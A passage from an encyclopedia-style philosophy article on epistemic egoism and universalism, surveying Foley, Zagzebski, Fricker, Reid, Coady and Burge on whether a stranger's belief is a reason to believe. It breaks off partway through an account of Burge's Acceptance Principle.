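# Epistemic egoism and epistemic universalism about other people's beliefs

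## The question and the positions on it

Epistemic egoism and epistemic universalism are rival views about whether another person's belief is in itself a reason to believe the same thing. Suppose someone learns that a stranger believes something, and she knows almost nothing else about the stranger. The epistemic egoist holds that this gives her no reason to believe it herself until her own evidence shows that the stranger is reliable on the subject. The epistemic universalist holds that it immediately gives her some reason, though further evidence may cancel it. The labels come from the philosopher Richard Foley, who defends a form of universalism in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001).

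Foley poses the question with a case in which a reader knows almost nothing of what people normally know about an informant. She has a list of beliefs but cannot find out whose they are, and Foley calls their owner Anonymous. Suppose one belief on the list is that a certain church tower is older than the nave beside it, and the reader has never thought about the tower. Should this entry affect her opinion at all? An egoist says it should leave her opinion unchanged, which does not mean she should disbelieve the claim. A universalist says she should now lean towards thinking the tower is older or, on a stronger version of the view, that she may simply believe it as long as nothing counts against it.

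Several philosophers came to the question through religion, where many people believe what those around them believe. Rollins (2015), in *Beliefs and Testimony as Social Evidence*, points out that "common consent" arguments, which infer that God exists from how many people think so, assume universalism. If one person's belief is no evidence until someone has checked that person's reliability, it is hard to see why a million unchecked beliefs would be evidence.

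### Belief, testimony and the ways others change a mind

People learn most of what they know about each other's beliefs by being told, so the question about Anonymous is easy to confuse with a question about honesty. Foley (2001) separates the two in his chapter on other people, *Self-Trust and the Authority of Others*. A listener can ask whether a speaker believes what he says or, assuming she has settled that, how his opinion should affect hers. Foley sets sincerity aside and pursues the second question. Anonymous suits that purpose because the list gives his actual beliefs, which rules out lying.

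The separation matters because beliefs and assertions can differ in how often they are true. Elizabeth Fricker's *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others* (2014) gives reasons why assertions might be true less often than beliefs, and a reason why they might be true more often. Speakers sometimes lie. They also mainly say what is surprising, and surprising beliefs are more likely to be false than the many dull ones nobody mentions. But a person who asserts something takes responsibility for it, and may be more careful about what she says than about what she privately thinks. A finding about people's beliefs in general therefore can't be applied unchanged to what they choose to report.

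A person whose sincerity is not in doubt can change the reader's mind about the tower in different ways. He might persuade her by argument, say by showing her where the masons cut the nave wall into older stonework. Once she has seen the join, his opinion gives her no further reason to accept the conclusion, and her position would be the same if he had been playing devil's advocate. Or he might be an architectural historian who has surveyed the building. She cannot follow his reasoning, but she accepts his view because she knows of his training. This is specialised authority, meaning credibility that she grants because of known training, evidence, position or record. Anonymous offers her neither an argument nor a credential, so his belief can count only through credibility that she would grant to anyone.

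The views differ on which of these routes a person should allow. An extreme egoist allows only persuasion, an ordinary egoist also allows specialised authority, and a universalist allows all of them.

### Prima facie reasons and defeaters

Universalists claim that a stranger's belief supplies a prima facie reason, not that it settles a question whatever else the listener knows. A prima facie reason counts unless there is a defeater, which is information that cancels or weakens it. Fricker describes two main kinds of defeater: strong evidence against the belief itself, such as building accounts that date the tower a century after the nave, and evidence that the believer is unreliable about the subject, such as a record of confident mistakes about medieval buildings.

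Egoists also treat other people's opinions as prima facie reasons, but only once there is evidence that the believer is reliable. They agree that the historian's opinion is such a reason and that the building accounts would defeat it. The two camps disagree about cases where there is no evidence about the believer yet. A universalist can still give the believer credit, because a lack of evidence about reliability is not a defeater. An egoist thinks that without such evidence there is no reason to defeat. Fricker compares the universalist's attitude to the presumption of innocence in British criminal law.

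Universalists are not always clear about how strong the prima facie reason is. On a modest reading, another person's belief is some evidence but may fall well short of what belief requires. On a full-weight reading, it is enough for outright belief unless something defeats it. Fricker takes Foley to hold the full-weight view, but notes that some of his statements would also fit the modest one. Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, reads him the same way.

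Probability makes the difference easier to see. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false, and a listener multiplies her prior odds by it to get her new odds. Anonymous's entry on the list can count as the report, since the reader learns of his belief from it. A ratio of 1 would leave her odds unchanged. A ratio of 3 would turn even odds on the tower into 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, but would raise a claim she had thought 1 per cent likely to only about 3 per cent. A modest universalist can accept all of these results, since she asks only that the ratio exceed 1. A full-weight universalist needs more, because 3 per cent is far too low for belief. The egoist can hold that she has no grounds for any ratio above 1, because she knows nothing of Anonymous's reliability. She does not have to claim that the true ratio is exactly 1.

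### What both sides accept about self-trust

Both egoists and universalists accept that nobody can prove her own faculties reliable without using them. This weakens part of egoism's appeal, which is that one's own faculties seem tried and tested while a stranger's do not.

Descartes is the standard example. He tried to guarantee what he "clearly and distinctly" perceived by proving that a good God exists, but he relied on clear and distinct perception to follow the proof. Fricker calls this epistemic circularity. Someone who began by not knowing whether her faculties were reliable could not come to know it by working through the argument, even if the conclusion is not among the premises, as it is in a plainly circular argument. To follow the argument, she must at least use her grasp of obvious truths and valid steps, and enough short-term memory to keep the steps in mind. Fricker thinks it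 plausible, though less certain, that longer-term memory, perception and introspection also lack any independent proof.

Zagzebski needs only the weaker claim that there is no independent test of our faculties as a whole. People do check one faculty against another, such as a memory against a fresh look or a perception against reasoning. She defends these checks as better than none, since many beliefs fail them. But passing them does not prove that the faculties as a whole are reliable, because each check depends on the reliability of another faculty.

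For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers hoped to show that a careful enough thinker could be confident of being mostly right. Classical foundationalism, the view that knowledge consists of beliefs whose truth is assured and other beliefs that these support, was meant to provide that confidence. Foley argues that it failed and that later substitutes fare no better. Hilary Putnam and Donald Davidson, for example, offered theories of reference and belief on which massive error is impossible. But the arguments for those theories rely on the same faculties whose reliability is in question, so a sceptic can doubt the arguments too.

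That leaves self-trust, which is reliance on one's own perception, memory and reasoning without independent proof that they are reliable. Zagzebski divides it into two parts, assuming that one's faculties are generally reliable and actually using them. Fricker counts the use alone as self-trust, and notes that a person can rely on her eyes with no opinion about how reliable they are, or even while doubting them. She thinks such reliance is permissible because nobody can have beliefs without it, and nobody can have a duty to avoid what she cannot avoid. Foley adds that beliefs are rational if they would survive the believer's own most searching criticism. He admits that a brain in a vat could meet this standard and still be wrong about nearly everything.

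So an egoist cannot object to universalism just because it involves trust without proof, since she already trusts herself without proof. Foley and Zagzebski think consistency then requires her to trust others in the same way. Fricker accepts everything in the last few paragraphs but denies that consistency requires this.

### The positions and their names

Zagzebski divides egoism more finely than Foley does. A strong egoist holds that once her own evidence shows that someone is reliable, she may take his beliefs into account but has no obligation to, while a weak egoist holds that she must. "Strong" refers to how much independence the egoist claims.

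| Position | What another's belief gives the listener | Foley's name in 2001 | Zagzebski's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme egoism | Never a reason; only arguments count | Egotism | Extreme epistemic egoism |
| Strong egoism | No reason until her evidence shows reliability; then she may count it | Egoism | Strong epistemic egoism |
| Weak egoism | No reason until her evidence shows reliability; then she must count it | Egoism (no separate name) | Weak epistemic egoism |
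| Modest universalism | Some evidence at once, unless something defeats it | Universalism | Weak universalism |
| Full-weight universalism | Enough for outright belief at once, unless something defeats it | Universalism | A stronger universalism |

Extreme egoism is the hardest of these positions to hold. Fricker calls it nearly incoherent because the extreme egoist cannot credit anyone else with knowing something she has not settled for herself. To accept that "he knows that the tower is older", she would have to accept that the tower is older. Still, Zagzebski says that many philosophers have endorsed extreme egoism. She classes Fricker as a weak egoist, which fits Fricker's view that people need empirical grounds before deferring to another person's opinion, and that withholding trust is irrational once they have those grounds. Zagzebski rejects every form of egoism, but she describes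 Foley's universalism as going further than that rejection. She claims that the belief of someone whose faculties resemble hers gives her some reason to share it, which puts her close to the modest universalist.

Two of these terms can mislead. In a later paper, *Universal Intellectual Trust* (2005), Foley uses "egoism" for the view that only persuasion counts, which his book calls "egotism". The paper's attacks on egoism are therefore attacks on extreme egoism, and they don't apply to someone who insists on checking credentials. Fricker uses "modest universalism" for a universalism that rests on contingent facts about human beings and reaches only as far as those facts do. "Modest" here doesn't refer to how much weight other people's beliefs should get, so a modest universalist in her sense may give full weight to a stranger's belief.

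### A difference of degree or of kind

Foley remarks in passing that egoism and universalism differ in degree. On this view, listeners differ in how much information about a person they require before they treat him as trustworthy, and the universalist requires very little. Fricker doubts this because she sees no middle position between presuming that another person is trustworthy until shown otherwise and asking for evidence first.

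Fricker's reply is sound as a point about rules, since a presumption that needs no support differs from a requirement that even slight evidence can satisfy. But a listener always has some information. Even the reader of Anonymous's list can suppose that Anonymous is a human being who grew up among other people and has working senses. An egoist may count such facts as evidence of reliability, at least on some subjects. Fricker does, because she thinks experience confirms that normal adults are right about dull everyday things. On those subjects she and Foley would treat Anonymous alike. They disagree about the more interesting entries on the list, such as the date of the tower, where Fricker wants to know of some training or experience and Foley does not. That looks like a disagreement over how much information a listener needs and for which topics, which is roughly what Foley said. They still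 differ in kind over what a listener with no further information needs, since Fricker requires a reason to believe the speaker and Foley requires a reason only for doubting him.

### Locke, Hume, Reid and the debate about testimony

John Locke holds an egoist position. First Things' *Lockean Individualism* relates Foley's summary of Locke's principles, under which people should base their opinions on their own evidence, meaning what they know with certainty, work out how probable a claim is on that evidence, and believe it with matching confidence. These principles give no obvious role to the mere fact that a stranger believes something.

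Thomas Reid is the classic universalist. He thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, so trust comes before any check of a speaker's record.

David Hume grounded our reliance on testimony in our experience of how often it proves true. Whether this view amounts to egoism depends on whose record the experience concerns. A listener who demands experience of the particular speaker is an egoist, but someone who has learned from experience that people are mostly right can give Anonymous some credit without knowing anything about Anonymous in particular. Foley rejects Hume's approach as well as Reid's, according to a review of his book in *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy* (2005).

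Hume's approach shows why this dispute differs from the older one between reductionists and anti-reductionists about testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) presents the older debate as one about where the justification for believing a speaker comes from. Reductionists trace it to perception, memory and inference, whereas anti-reductionists hold that testimony is a source of justification in its own right. Both can accept a default rule that, in normal conditions, a hearer is right to accept what a speaker asserts unless she has special reason to object. Reductionists will say that background experience already justifies this rule. Universalism is a similar default rule about other people's beliefs, and it too leaves open what justifies it. Foley defends it on empirical grounds, so he is a universalist but not an anti-reductionist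 of Reid's sort. The review in *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy* blurs this distinction by treating "universalism" as Foley's word for Reid's position, even though Foley rejects Reid's claim that other people's word is *necessarily* credible.

The standard examples also differ. The encyclopedia's core case is a stranger who answers a simple question, such as how to get to a petrol station. The hearer has no special knowledge of him, just as the reader has none of Anonymous, but the stranger is taking part in a conversation. He has little motive to deceive, would be embarrassed if caught, and knows that the hearer will reject anything wildly implausible. The hearer therefore has reasons to trust his answer that the reader of Anonymous's list lacks.

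## The case for default trust that starts from trust in oneself

Foley and Zagzebski both try to derive trust in strangers from the trust that people already have in themselves. They argue that someone who relies on her own faculties without proof that they are reliable, and who knows how much other people resemble her, has no good reason to demand such proof before trusting others. Neither tries to prove that strangers are reliable. Foley appeals to facts about where people's beliefs come from and how alike their minds are, while Zagzebski appeals more to what a person must accept if she cares about the truth.

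### Foley's argument from shared origins and shared equipment

Foley's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A person reasonably trusts her own faculties and opinions, although she cannot prove without circularity that they are reliable.
2. She took many of her beliefs, and the concepts in which she frames them, from other people, and she formed many of the rest against that background.
3. If those people had been mostly wrong, she would probably be mostly wrong too. By trusting herself she commits herself to thinking them broadly reliable.
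4. Most people alive now learned from much the same sources, have the same kinds of senses, memory and reasoning, and live in similar surroundings.
5. She therefore risks inconsistency if she trusts herself and does not trust them.
6. So another person's opinion gives her a prima facie reason to share it, even if she knows nothing else about that person.

We get concepts as well as facts from other people. Someone who wonders whether a church tower is older than its nave already has the concept of a nave and believes that builders often add to churches over centuries. She absorbed nearly all of this from parents, teachers and books, much of it in childhood and without much thought. If she now decides to believe only people whose reliability she has established, she makes that decision using concepts and beliefs that came largely from people she never checked. She can't discard them and start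 again, because she would have too little left to check anyone with.

An egoist can, without contradicting herself, believe that she is reliable and have no opinion about whether Anonymous is. But she can't easily explain why she treats the two of them differently. If she asks why her own opinions deserve trust, she will mention that she has normal senses and a normal memory, and that the people who taught her were mostly right. She believes the same of almost everyone else. Foley therefore writes of a "threat" of inconsistency and of "pressure" to trust others, rather than of a contradiction. He still thinks that a person who trusts herself is irrational if she gives a stranger's opinion no weight and has no reason to distrust him. Fricker denies this, arguing that people with similar faculties may train and use them very differently.

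Fricker also points out that a person is under pressure to trust others because she knows they resemble her, not because of the resemblance itself. She gains that knowledge through her own faculties, so an egoist has no ground for ignoring it.

Foley calls his conclusion contingent because it depends on how human beings happen to live. Suppose the reader of Anonymous's list discovers that Anonymous grew up in a sealed compound where his teachers deliberately taught him falsehoods. Her trust in herself no longer commits her to trusting what he learned there, though she might still trust his eyesight. Foley makes an exception for people with such an extraordinary upbringing. His argument would also give no reason to trust another kind of thinker whose senses and history had nothing in common with ours.

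The argument also looks stronger for dull everyday beliefs than for more interesting ones, a distinction Fricker draws. If Anonymous believes that there was a heron on the church roof this morning, the reader can trace his belief to the same kinds of eyes and memory that she relies on. But dating the tower takes some knowledge of masonry or documents, and her trust in her own eyes gives her little evidence about whether he has it.

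Axel Gelfert, who reviewed Foley's book for *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy*, doubts that people are similar enough for the argument to apply very widely. Modern Western societies are diverse and fragmented, so two people in the same country may have grown up in different intellectual surroundings. He also observes that people from different cultures learn from one another remarkably well, which suggests that they share more than they realise. But Foley still needs to say which similarities matter. Until he does, the argument is much more secure for beliefs about herons than for beliefs about towers.

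Foley gives the same argument for trusting one's own past and future opinions. A person's earlier self had the same faculties and passed on many of her present beliefs, so she has a prima facie reason to believe what she once believed. In one of his cases, a person rediscovers a diary she wrote and had forgotten, which puts her in much the same position as the reader of Anonymous's list.

Foley adds two principles to the default, which apply to both other people and past selves. Under his "priority thesis", if another opinion conflicts with a person's present one, the conflict defeats the reason that the other opinion would have given her. Under his "special reasons thesis", she may still defer if something indicates that the other person, or her earlier self, was better placed to judge. So Anonymous's entry counts if the reader has no view about the tower. If she already thinks the nave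 is older, the entry gives her no reason to change her mind unless she learns, for instance, that he has studied the building accounts. This confines default trust mostly to questions that a person has left open. It also suits Foley's wish to leave room for iconoclasts who rationally reject their contemporaries' most cherished opinions.

### Zagzebski's objection about shared sources

Zagzebski agrees with Foley that if one person is reliable, many others probably are too, but she thinks shared sources are the wrong reason to believe this. Suppose someone is reliable and took 90 per cent of her beliefs from a certain group. It does not follow that any particular member of the group is reliable. It also does not follow that the group as a whole is reliable, unless its members passed most of their beliefs on to her. Otherwise, the beliefs they passed on may be more accurate than the rest.

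A person's beliefs can be much more reliable than those of the people she learned from. For example, Nora has 1,000 beliefs, and 900 of them are true. She took 900 of her beliefs from the people of her village, and 810 of those are true. The villagers hold 9,000 beliefs between them, so they passed on only a tenth. If 40 per cent of the other 8,100 are true, the villagers have 3,240 + 810 = 4,050 true beliefs, which is 45 per cent of their total, compared with 90 per cent for Nora.

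The result changes if the villagers passed on most of what they believed. If they gave Nora 8,100 of their 9,000 beliefs, and 90 per cent of those were true, then at least 81 per cent of all their beliefs were true, even if everything they kept back was false. In either case, an individual villager can still be a bad source. One who gave Nora ten beliefs, nine of them false, accounts for only nine of her hundred errors.

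People probably pass on their beliefs selectively. Parents and teachers tend to teach what they are surest of and keep many of their guesses to themselves. Anonymous's list includes his guesses too. Even if he had been one of Nora's teachers, her good record would be little evidence for an entry he never thought worth teaching.

Foley has a partial answer, because he also appeals to contemporaries who learned from the same sources. Suppose a neighbour took the same 900 beliefs from the village and has 1,000 beliefs in all. Since 810 of the inherited ones are true, at least 81 per cent of his beliefs are true. But Nora already has those 900 beliefs. She can learn something new only from his other 100, and the 81 per cent figure holds even if all of those are false. Their shared origins therefore give her most reason to trust him about what she already believes.

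People also inherit standards of judgement from one another, which the example leaves out. Allan Gibbard makes a related argument about these standards in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), a book about normative judgement, or judgement about what it makes sense to do and feel. A person who trusts her present judgement has to think that the influences that formed it were mostly sound, and many of those influences were other people. To reject other people's influence from now on, she would need some reason to think that it was acceptable until now but no longer is. This doesn't show that any particular stranger is reliable, but it puts the burden of justification on someone who wants to close her mind to unchecked influence after it has already formed most of her judgement.

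Keith Lehrer (1997) also starts from self-trust. He thinks that human beings are distinctive in being able to evaluate their own beliefs and desires, and that self-trust is the keystone of the system they use to do so. On his account, this system can resolve conflicts between people as well as within one person. Fricker groups him with Foley and Zagzebski among philosophers who think that self-trust rationally requires trust in others.

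Zagzebski accepts the other half of Foley's case, which appeals to the similarity of people's faculties. People discover by using their own faculties that others have the same ones. If a person assumes that she is generally trustworthy, and has no reason to think she is more reliable overall than other people, then to be consistent she must assume that they are generally trustworthy too.

### The dilemma for the egoist

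An egoist could accept all of that and still rely only on herself. Zagzebski concedes this, because a person can think a source reliable without using it. Someone may think two encyclopaedias equally good and only ever open one. A person has to rely on her own faculties because she has nothing to use in their place, but she can choose whether to rely on anyone else's.

Zagzebski then considers why an egoist would choose not to rely on other people's faculties. The egoist has granted that those faculties are reliable means of getting the truth, so she can't be avoiding them because they are worse. She must be relying on her own faculties just because they are hers. She gives up a vast number of truths that other people could have given her, so she values her own faculties more than the truth. Zagzebski calls this ethical egoism in the realm of the intellect. An ethical egoist gives other people's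 interests no weight except where they serve her own, and this egoist treats other people's minds the same way. Her position is consistent, but Zagzebski thinks it is very implausible.

The other kind of egoist cares more about the truth than about her own faculties, and avoids relying on others because she thinks that is the better strategy. Zagzebski believes most real egoists are of this kind and argues that they are inconsistent.

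The two options do not cover every egoist. A person may want to understand why something is true as well as to be right about it, and accepting a stranger's opinion does not give her that understanding. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, Baril similarly thinks that working out moral and religious beliefs for oneself may be an important part of living well. Someone who relies on herself for that reason does not value her faculties simply because they are hers, and she need not be indifferent to the truth. But this defence suits questions about how to live much better than questions about the age of a tower.

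In *Ethical and epistemic egoism and the ideal of autonomy*, Zagzebski (2007) argued that all three degrees of egoism are incoherent, and that intellectual autonomy, as people commonly understand it, is too. "Incoherent" is too strong for an egoist who openly prefers her own faculties to the truth, since Zagzebski allows in her later paper that this egoist is consistent.

### From extreme egoism to weak egoism

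Zagzebski's argument against the egoist who cares about the truth proceeds in stages, each using only what the egoist already accepts. An extreme egoist begins with her own faculties and existing beliefs. In a world like ours, she will use those faculties to discover that some other people are good sources of truth, just as she discovers by perception and induction that grass will grow. Suppose she asks a church's caretaker twenty questions about the building, checks every answer herself and finds nineteen of them right. If she infers that his next answer is probably true, she is making the same kind of inference as she makes about grass. She trusts that kind of inference, so by her own standards she may believe him, which makes her a strong egoist.

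A strong egoist thinks that she may also decline to believe the caretaker. But Zagzebski argues that if she judges by her own faculties that she may trust him, she needs a reason not to, and that reason must come from her faculties too. She may have one, for example if his answer conflicts with something else she believes or if her evidence about him is mixed. But often she will have none, and then her own faculties lead her to conclude that she ought to trust him, which makes her a weak egoist.

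This step is convincing if the requirement applies only to someone who is trying to settle the question. For her, ignoring the caretaker would be like trying to find out the temperature while ignoring a thermometer that she knows to be accurate. Without that restriction, the step would seem to conflict with Zagzebski's earlier claim that nobody has to rely on every source she thinks trustworthy. A person may ignore the caretaker simply because she doesn't care how old the tower is.

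None of this gives a weak egoist a reason to trust Anonymous. The caretaker earned trust by giving nineteen right answers, and the egoist can still withhold trust from anyone who has not earned it.

### From weak egoism to trust without a record

Zagzebski asks what the weak egoist's trust in herself is based on. This egoist cares about the truth, so she is committed to being conscientious, which for Zagzebski means letting that care govern how she forms beliefs. She has evidence that she tends to be right when she is conscientious. But she gathered and assessed that evidence with her own faculties, so she had to trust her own conscientious effort before she had any record of success.

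Suppose she meets someone with similar abilities, in similar circumstances, who is as careful as she is when she trusts herself. If she insists on seeing his record before trusting him, she requires something of him that she did not require of herself. Zagzebski concludes that the egoist has no rational basis for trusting herself more than him, other things being equal, and must therefore give up weak egoism too.

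But she has to perceive that he is conscientious, perhaps by seeing him check the masonry a second time or hearing him admit what he does not know. An egoist can reply that these observations are evidence of reliability, and that she has always accepted such evidence. Zagzebski's best answer is that the egoist trusted her own care before she had any evidence that care leads to truth, so she should credit other people's care without such evidence too. That is a good answer when a stranger's care is visible, but it does not apply to Anonymous, because his list does not show how he came to his beliefs.

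In the case of Anonymous, Zagzebski has to rely on shared faculties alone. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) says that the prima facie reason these faculties supply always has some weight, though it may be easy to defeat, and that it is stronger when the believer is conscientious.

The philosopher Charity Anderson objected that this commits people to very little. A weak reason will seldom change what anyone believes, and most people are not conscientious most of the time, so the stronger reason will seldom apply. Zagzebski takes no position on how often a universalist and an egoist would reach different beliefs, but she replies that they differ in attitude even when they agree. A universalist treats strangers as innocent until proven guilty, an ordinary egoist asks them to prove their innocence, and an extreme egoist presumes them guilty. She thinks the universalist's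 attitude makes people humbler and more realistic about their own defects. Even if it does, that benefit is no reason to think that what Anonymous believes about the tower is likely to be true.

Zagzebski also has an unusual view of the kind of reason a stranger's belief supplies. She separates theoretical reasons, which are third-personal and often called evidence, from deliberative reasons, which a person has from her own standpoint when she decides what to believe. A mason's bill that dates the tower is a theoretical reason, while trust in oneself and trust in others are deliberative reasons. She holds that the two kinds do not aggregate. If so, the reader cannot simply add Anonymous's opinion to the mason's bill, and a likelihood ratio does not capture everything his opinion contributes. This gives her a way to resist an egoist who demands evidence that strangers are reliable, but it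 also makes it harder to see how the mason's bill could outweigh a stranger's opinion, as it clearly should.

### Whether the reasons for self-trust carry over to other people

How far self-trust extends may depend on why it is rational. As Baril explains, Zagzebski's book defends self-trust by appeal to dissonance, the conflict people feel among their beliefs, emotions and desires. In the book's account, being rational is doing a better job of what people naturally do, and people naturally resolve such conflicts. For example, a woman who believes she turned off her sprinklers gives up that belief when she hears them start. The conflict that comes from realising that one cannot prove one's faculties reliable is harder to resolve. Zagzebski thinks reflective self-trust resolves it best, because someone who relied on her faculties while doubting them would be in conflict with herself.

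She then applies the argument to other people, on the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Their faculties resemble one's own, so general trust in oneself requires general trust in them. She argues similarly about sincerity. A person who naturally tells the truth, and departs from it only for some special reason, has some reason to think that people with similar dispositions are telling the truth too. This extends the argument from strangers' beliefs to what they say, a question that Foley sets aside.

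Baril objects that the reason for trusting oneself does not carry over to trusting others. Suppose someone trusts herself because she will get a cupcake if she does. Joe's faculties are like hers, but nobody has offered her a cupcake for trusting him, so she has no reason to do so. Likewise, relief from dissonance gives her a reason to trust Joe only if trusting him brings relief too. Baril adds that the objection also applies if the reason for self-trust is that people can't help trusting themselves, since they can often avoid trusting others.

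Zagzebski could reply that distrusting Joe also causes dissonance once a person sees how similar he is to herself. But plenty of people distrust strangers without feeling any conflict, and the reply gives them no reason to stop. Baril's point about necessity is also a problem for Foley, because part of his case for self-trust is that inquiry could not begin without it. To avoid the objection, both philosophers need a reason for self-trust that concerns the faculties themselves and so applies to Joe too, such as the fact that normal human eyesight is accurate at close range.

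### Large numbers of believers

If one stranger's belief is some reason to agree with him, the agreement of many strangers ought to be a stronger reason. Zagzebski accepts this only if they reached the belief independently. If a million people all got a belief from the same person, their belief may be worth no more than his. When very large numbers of people share a belief and many of them have no connection with each other, she thinks we should trust them more than we would trust one person or a few.

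She uses this to support the common consent (*consensus gentium*) argument for God's existence, which she traces to Cicero. People all over the world and in every period have believed in a deity, and on her view this gives others a reason to do so. She had already argued from self-trust to this conclusion in *Epistemic Self-Trust and the Consensus Gentium Argument* (2011). She does not present the argument as a proof of God's existence. People may find that the reason is defeated by something they trust more than the faculties they share with believers.

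Independence is hard to establish for religious beliefs. Many people take theirs from the community they grew up in, so a thousand believers in one town may provide little more evidence than one. Believers in societies that had almost no contact with each other would add more. Foley's argument makes the problem worse because it recommends trusting strangers partly on the grounds that they learned from the same sources as everyone else, and to that extent their agreement is not independent. Zagzebski relies on shared faculties instead, but these can mislead everyone in the same way. For example, the moon looks larger to nearly everyone when it is near the horizon, but adding more observers doesn't make it likely that the moon has grown. The strength of the evidence from agreement therefore depends on how correlated people's errors are, as well as on how many people agree.

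### People one admires

Zagzebski gives more weight to beliefs that are common among people whose thinking she admires than to beliefs that are common among people who share only general human faculties with her. She says that if a person admires someone else's thinking as much as her own, she commits herself to trusting it as much as her own. If she admires it more, she may trust it more, even without evidence that the other person is more reliable.

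Her defence of trust in emotions resembles her defence of trust in perception and memory. We cannot show without circularity that emotions are reliable guides, but a normal life requires trusting some of them, and some survive reflection. She trusts admiration, love and indignation, but has little trust in anger and none in jealousy. She grants that emotions tend to be exaggerated, but points out that what they exaggerate may still be the right response.

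Trust can go further when a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to be right if she adopts the belief of a thinker she admires than if she tries to work the question out herself. That thinker may then become what Zagzebski calls an epistemic authority, whose belief replaces her own reasons on the question rather than adding to them. Zagzebski thinks that even an egoist should accept this test for authority, and a weak egoist has little reason to refuse it.

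An egoist will object to trusting admiration without evidence. People admire eloquence and confidence as well as care, and someone who has never checked whether the people she admires are usually right may not know which of these qualities she is responding to. The philosopher John Cottingham worried similarly that moral outlooks owe so much to historical accident that people should doubt their own judgement of who is a trustworthy moral authority. Zagzebski replied that people can still recognise the wisdom of Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha, and that there is no better alternative to trusting the wisest people and our ability to identify them. Her reply is most persuasive for figures whose ideas many generations have examined. It gives less reason to trust a living speaker, and no reason to trust Anonymous, since the reader knows nothing about him that she could admire.

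Zagzebski also concludes that disagreement arises within self-trust, rather than between trust in oneself and trust in someone else, as people usually describe it. A person's trust in those she admires comes from trusting her own admiration. If an admired friend tells the reader that the nave is older, the reader has to choose between her own judgement about the church and her own judgement about her friend. Agreement supports self-trust, and Zagzebski counts it as a check on one's faculties, alongside memory and perception. She even says that if few of the people she trusts are egoists, this supports her rejection of egoism, though an egoist would first want to know how reliable those people are about epistemology.

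## The case for default trust that starts from testimony and reason

Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge start from testimony rather than from trust in oneself. To explain why people may believe what others tell them, Reid appeals to human nature, Coady to what a shared language requires, and Burge to what it is to be rational.

### Reid's two dispositions

Reid gives his account in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), which is reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*. He asks how people come to rely on one another to keep using words in the same way. They know from experience only how others used words in the past, and speakers are free to change their usage. A promise would not help, because a listener must trust a speaker's words before she can rely on his promise. Reid concludes that people rely on one another in this way by nature.

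Reid thinks that people have two natural dispositions that fit together. The "principle of veracity" is a tendency to speak the truth, in the sense of saying what one really thinks. The "principle of credulity" is a tendency to believe what others say. He claims that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, because people need a motive to lie but not to tell the truth. He compares lying to taking a nauseating medicine, which nobody does for its own sake.

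Reid's best argument for the second disposition concerns children. If people learned to trust others by reasoning from experience, their trust would grow with their experience and reasoning ability, so small children would believe nobody and the shrewdest adults would be the most trusting. In fact, children believe everything until someone deceives them, and experience then makes them more cautious. Reid also claims that young children always tell the truth, which is doubtful, but the argument about credulity does not depend on it.

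An egoist can object that this explains why people trust each other without showing that they are right to. Reid's comparison with induction suggests a reply. People expect water to freeze tomorrow at the same temperature as today. Reid agrees with Hume that this expectation does not come from reason, and he attributes it to instinct. Someone who relies on that instinct can't dismiss trust in testimony merely because it is instinctive too. But this does not show that the two instincts are equally accurate, and Reid thinks both need correction. People learn to suspect some witnesses, just as they learn to tell real connections in nature from accidental ones.

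It is hard to tell how much weight Reid gives to a stranger's word. He says that human judgement tips towards belief by itself when nothing is in the opposite scale, which sounds like full weight. But he also calls the "native and intrinsic authority" of testimony very slight compared with the evidence of many disinterested witnesses who could not have colluded. The two remarks are compatible, since a small weight can tip the balance when the opposite scale is empty, though it would not be enough for a claim the listener already has good reason to doubt.

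Foley takes Reid to hold that testimony is necessarily credible. Patrick Rysiew thinks Reid treats its credibility as a contingent first principle, which people may accept without argument although it could have been false. The *Inquiry* supports Rysiew's reading. Reid says there that if nature had given speakers no leaning towards the truth, children would have lied as often as they told the truth. In his later *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), Reid also allows that some first principles yield only probable conclusions, such as the principle that two witnesses are better than one if they are equally honest and equally well placed to know. Even on Rysiew's reading, Reid differs from Foley, because a first principle needs no support from facts about how people come by their beliefs.

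### Coady's argument from language

Coady's *Testimony* (1992) criticises Hume's appeal to experience. Coady argues that if a community has a public language in which people report things, a good many of those reports must be true. His argument does not assume that people are naturally truthful. Suppose visitors study some Martians whose apparent reports about things out of sight turn out to be false whenever the visitors check. Coady thinks the visitors would have no grounds for calling these utterances reports, because the Martians could not learn about the world from them and a Martian child could not use them to learn what the words mean.

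The way children learn words helps to explain why. A child can learn the word "heron" because the people around her mostly use it when a heron is nearby. If they used it just as often for pigeons, or for nothing, she would have no pattern to learn. If they said "there is a heron" only when there was none, a visitor would do better to translate the sentence as "there is no heron", which would make their reports true.

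But a language can survive even if only some kinds of report are mostly true. Suppose villagers make 1,000 reports in a month, 800 about things a hearer can soon see for herself and 200 about the distant past. If 95 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second are true, then 760 + 40 = 800 of the reports are true. Children in this village would have no trouble learning to talk, but a villager who told them the age of a church tower would probably be wrong.

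A defender of Coady might reply that falsehood cannot spread very far without destroying the practice of reporting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about lies, which have to remain fairly uncommon because liars depend on other people's trust. The reply works for falsehoods that people discover, but honest mistakes about the distant past may never come to light, so they can be common without reducing trust. Coady's argument, like Foley's, therefore supports trust in reports about herons much better than trust in reports about medieval towers.

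### Burge's Acceptance Principle

Burge defends default trust in "Content Preservation" (1993). His Acceptance Principle holds that a person may accept what someone else presents as true if she understands it and has no stronger reasons not to. Graham, in "Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony" (2018), gives the example of a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane. Under Burge's principle, the hearer may believe the stranger without knowing anything about her honesty.

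Many philosophers would accept this as a rule for ordinary conversation. Burge also thinks that it has an *a priori* basis, meaning one that does not depend on observing how people behave. He argues in three steps:

1. An intelligible assertion is a sign that a rational being produced it.
2. A rational being has capacities such as perception, memory and reasoning that tend to produce true beliefs, and it does not assert things that it is in no position to judge. Rationality is therefore a sign of truth.
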